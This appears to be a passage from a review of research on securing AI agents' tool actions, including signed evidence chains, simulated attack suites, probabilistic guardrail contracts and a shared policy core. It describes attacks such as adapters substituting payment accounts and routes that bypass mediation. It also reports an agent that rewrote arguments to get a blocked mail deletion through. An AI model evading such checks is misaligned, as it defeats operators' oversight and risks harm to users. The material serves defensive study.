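A compromised adapter could insert an attacker's account instead. The signature would still be valid, because it proves only that the adapter produced this action, not that the account belongs to merchant 9 or even that the operator had authorised this adapter to make the change. A list of permitted tools would not block the substitution, since the action is still a transfer. If the system issues a permit for the exact action after the adapter has run, the permit covers the attacker's account.

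Checks often cover only the tool being called. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, all of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none requires a call's values, such as the account to be paid, to be authorised before it runs. In a test, LangChain's default settings executed an unauthorised payout. In Zheng and Yang's example, though, checking the values before the adapter runs would not be enough, because the destination is still the correct alias at that point.

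Having the adapter sign both the old and the new value would create a record of the change without showing that it was right. The missing evidence has to come from someone other than the adapter. In CONTINUITY, it comes from a trusted directory of merchants, which signs a statement *w* linking the alias to its account. Let *v* be the approved destination and *v*′ the one in the final action. The verifier requires

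*v* = *w*.alias and *v*′ = *w*.account.

It also checks that the directory is authorized to vouch for this kind of lookup, and that the statement is current and applies to this person, task, adapter and contract. The adapter can't forge a statement for the attacker's account because it doesn't have the directory's key. A genuine statement about another merchant doesn't satisfy the first equation.

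The verifier can't check whether the directory is correct. If a clerk enters the wrong account for merchant 9, the payment goes to that account with a complete set of valid proofs.

Permitted transformations could also help with signed tool calls, since a guardrail that masks data would break their signatures. A contract could allow the guardrail to replace email addresses with placeholders and change nothing else, and a verifier could compare the original and masked calls. However, Zheng and Yang implemented only the alias rule. Converting between message formats would need many more rules, and even the rules in isloss miss some losses.

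### From the first permission to the final check

The chain of evidence begins with a root grant, a signed statement of who the agent acts for, which tools it may use, and within what limits. A grant for a finance task might allow payments of up to 1,000,000 cents. A separate trusted component signs the first message, and the verifier checks that it stays within the grant. Later components can't add authority without another verified grant.

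Values from untrusted sources need extra permission, which Zheng and Yang call a typed release. If the payment amount comes from an emailed invoice, a trusted validator can release that amount for that field in that task, subject to a tighter limit such as 20,000 cents. The release contains a fingerprint of the exact value, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different amount below the limit. Without a release, the system refers the payment to a person.

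After the verifier accepts the whole chain, it issues a single-use permit. The component that carries out the payment, called the finality sink, then checks again that the caller, action and policy match the permit and that nobody has revoked it. If an application retries a payment that has already gone through, the sink returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Wang and Tian's attested gateway also produces a signed record, but it covers the route to a model provider rather than the reasons for allowing an action.

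Zheng and Yang prove that these checks are sufficient under seven conditions. The proof follows the chain from the root grant, which limits the first message. Each valid step then preserves a field, reduces authority or makes a change that satisfies its rule, so the final message is connected to the grant at every step. The permit covers exactly that message, and the sink checks it just before acting. The last condition is complete mediation, which means that every action must go through such a sink. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge the signatures or find two messages with the same fingerprint.

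The guarantee covers actions at these sinks, not everything an agent writes. Ana's address could still leave the company in a prompt unless the company also required a permit for calls to the model provider.

### What happened in 2,560 simulated attacks

Zheng and Yang wrote 32 classes of fault, such as a missing source label, a substituted destination and a revoked grant. They applied each class in four domains (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and generated 20 instances of each combination:

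32 × 4 × 20 = 2,560 attacks.

They added 700 harmless tasks, 300 of which used released outside data, and 200 ambiguous tasks in which an outside value had not been released. The tests used no language model. Each attack began with the harmful action or faulty step already in place, so a model's refusal could not improve the system's results.

They ran every case on CONTINUITY and on six simpler arrangements.

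| Arrangement | Attacks that caused harm | Fault and domain pairs contained, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 0 |
| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% | 4 |
| Policy and source checks at the gateway | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% | 24 |
| Gateway check and final permit | 65.6% | 44 |
| CONTINUITY | 0% | 128 |

The strongest of the simpler arrangements has a check at each end but doesn't connect them, which is the weakness in the payment example. All seven arrangements completed every harmless task. CONTINUITY referred all 200 ambiguous tasks to a person, as did two simpler arrangements, one that checked sources and one that combined a gateway check with a final permit.

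Zheng and Yang also removed CONTINUITY's checks one at a time and ran one instance of each of the 128 pairs.

| Check removed | Pairs that caused harm again |
|---|---|
| Sources of individual fields | 24 |
| Compliance with contracts | 24 |
| Complete mediation | 24 |
| Authentication of the starting grant | 16 |
| Validation of releases | 12 |
| Evidence for transformations | 8 |
| Protection against replay | 8 |
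| Any one of nine others, such as the check for revoked grants | 4 each |
| The rule that authority never grows | 0 |

The rule in the last row is still necessary. Its result is zero because other checks happened to stop the same faults, and a different fault might get past them.

The median time to verify a chain was 4.21 milliseconds. Producing the chain, verifying it, issuing the permit and carrying out the simulated action took 7.17 milliseconds, and 95% of runs took no more than 8.07. These times exclude the network, the model, outside policy services and permanent storage. The proof takes up about 12 kilobytes for a three-step chain and about 49 for a twenty-step chain, because the prototype stores a full copy of the message at each step.

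### How much the zero is worth

Zheng and Yang, co-founders of the security company ZAST.AI, built both the system and the attacks. Each fault in the suite breaks a rule they had already identified, so the result is good evidence that the prototype enforces those rules but weak evidence about faults nobody thought to include. Zheng and Yang describe it similarly, as a test of conformance and not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

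The test is also smaller than it looks, because its 2,560 attacks are closer to 32 distinct tests. With the combined gateway check and final permit, 84 of the 128 pairs were not contained, which matches the reported 65.6%. The other arrangements follow the same pattern, so the 20 instances within each pair apparently all succeeded or all failed. Every count of pairs in both tables is also a multiple of four, as one would expect if the domain made no difference.

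For the same reason, 65.6% is not a failure rate for any product. Zheng and Yang built the simpler arrangements to show what happens when particular checks are missing, not to reproduce named systems. More faults in the adapter would have raised the suite's figure, and more replayed permits would have lowered it.

The first version of the project's prototype shows how a team can miss an assumption. Anyone with a component's key could sign a made-up starting message, with any amount of authority, and then sign the rest of the chain. Checking that authority never grew didn't prevent this, because the authority was excessive from the start. The current version has separate trusted keys for the first message and the grant. Its code is public, so other researchers can add their own faults and rerun the suite.

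Some assumptions remain outside the code. An attacker who controls the adapter's key can imitate only the adapter, but one who controls the key for root grants can authorise almost anything. The surrounding software has to record everything the model was shown, and the verifier can't detect an omission from that record. The simulated sink keeps its list of used permits in memory and updates it in a single step, whereas a real payment service may fail halfway through or receive two requests at once. Zheng and Yang proved their theorem for an abstract model and did not formally verify that the Python code matches it.

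Complete mediation may be the hardest condition to meet. If a nightly job at Ana's company can call the bank directly, that call bypasses the chain of proofs on the normal path. Mediation can also be lost during use, as it was in DeepSeek Harness when a mode change moved a policy check behind an approval plugin. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, notes that many policy tools, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, run as a library in the same process as the agent, where other code can in principle bypass them. CONTINUITY's sinks would need to run somewhere the agent's code can't reach, and only they should have access to the bank's credentials.

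### When a component can promise only a probability

CONTINUITY's checks give the same answer every time, but a guardrail that uses a language model may be right only 95% of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for such components. Its example is a care robot with three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, the second checks that conditions in the building allow it, and the third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption, but the guarantee holds only with some probability.

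With illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the chance that all three layers succeed is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77,

however their failures are related. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.787, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. That is doubtful when the layers use the same model. A third method multiplies the first layer's rate by the rate at which each later layer succeeds when the earlier ones have. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these rates may be higher. With assumed values of 0.94 and 0.96, the result is

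0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

This formula is exact, but the rates are hard to measure. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Replacing the model also means measuring the rates again. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

One of its formulas also gives a maximum, which Bensalem and colleagues wrongly present as another minimum. The formula adds the chances that two layers fail together to the first bound, but leaves out the subtraction for all three failing at once. In their example it gives 0.830, while the full calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. A company that relied on this "minimum" would overstate its safety.

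The larger claim, that a safe agent needs at least these three layers, fits a robot better than a gateway, because a program that drafts invoice reminders has no movements to control. The chaining of probabilities would still apply to such a program, for instance when a converter, a guardrail and a policy check run in sequence.

### A theorem about connecting two systems

CONTINUITY checks each action as it happens. For some properties, developers can instead prove before deployment that a combination is safe. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (Barbanera, 2026) does this for communicating finite state machines, which are simplified programs that move between a fixed set of states by sending and receiving messages through queues.

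To connect two systems, a designer turns one participant in each into a partial gateway, which forwards chosen messages to the other system and handles the rest itself. In one example, a household robot's humidifying task goes to a separate humidifier while the robot keeps its other jobs. A third system, the connection policy, describes how the two gateways exchange the forwarded messages.

The theorem states that if both original systems and the connection policy are free of deadlock, so is the combination. The same is true of two other properties: no participant is left facing only messages it can't accept, and the system can always continue unless everyone has finished. These three results require that neither chosen participant has a state in which both sending and receiving are possible. A fourth property, that no message is left unread when everyone has finished, is preserved without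 this restriction.

The designer must also choose which messages to forward so that, if a participant handles one message itself in a given state, it has no other option in that state. In Barbanera's example of breaking this rule, a gateway can either wait for a message to forward or send one of its own. It sends its own, and the other message arrives too late and stays in the queue forever. Before they were combined, both systems and the connection policy were free of such leftover messages.

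Even with these conditions, the theorem doesn't cover lock-freedom, which rules out a participant that is permanently stuck while the others continue. It also doesn't cover whether a message's content is correct, so a gateway that sends every payment to the wrong merchant could satisfy all four properties. Like CONTINUITY, the theorem requires the designer to check the connection as well as the parts.

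### One decision core for several harnesses

Another option is to have fewer controls that need to agree. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) puts all decisions in one core and uses adapters to connect it to DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and a third harness, OpenClaw. The core checks whether the operator or an approval permits an action and whether the data in the action may go to its destination. An approval covers only the exact tool and arguments, and by default lasts 30 minutes and three uses.

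The core is identical everywhere, but what it can do varies by system. In the tests, it could block calls in DeepSeek Harness but could only record them in OpenCode. The agent made the targeted call at least once in all twelve business scenarios on OpenCode and in two of the twelve on DeepSeek Harness. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of blocking, because the instruction that carried the scenario's content reached the agent only on OpenCode.

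AGATE traces data to its source by comparing outgoing text with fingerprints of text the agent has read. In one test, the core blocked a request to delete mail permanently, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later request reached the simulated mail tool. Six of eleven harmless file tasks also triggered at least one denial, mostly because the agent had a legitimate reason to reuse text.

CONTINUITY requires a signed source record for a protected value and refuses or refers the action if the record is missing, so it would not depend on matching text. But someone has to produce that record after a model has read, summarised and rewritten the material, and Zheng and Yang supplied it ready-made in their tests. AGATE's results are less tidy, partly because Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran it with real models in existing harnesses.

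A single core also needs adapters that can describe every action to it. In Shaw's larger set of tests, the hook for coding agents could not express 1,188 of 1,540 cases. The 347 cases it could express and decide all got the same decision as inside the agent's own code. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a library with a similar design, a single policy with a thin adapter for each framework. Some frameworks don't let outside code stop an action before it happens, so the library includes a table showing where it cannot enforce a contract.
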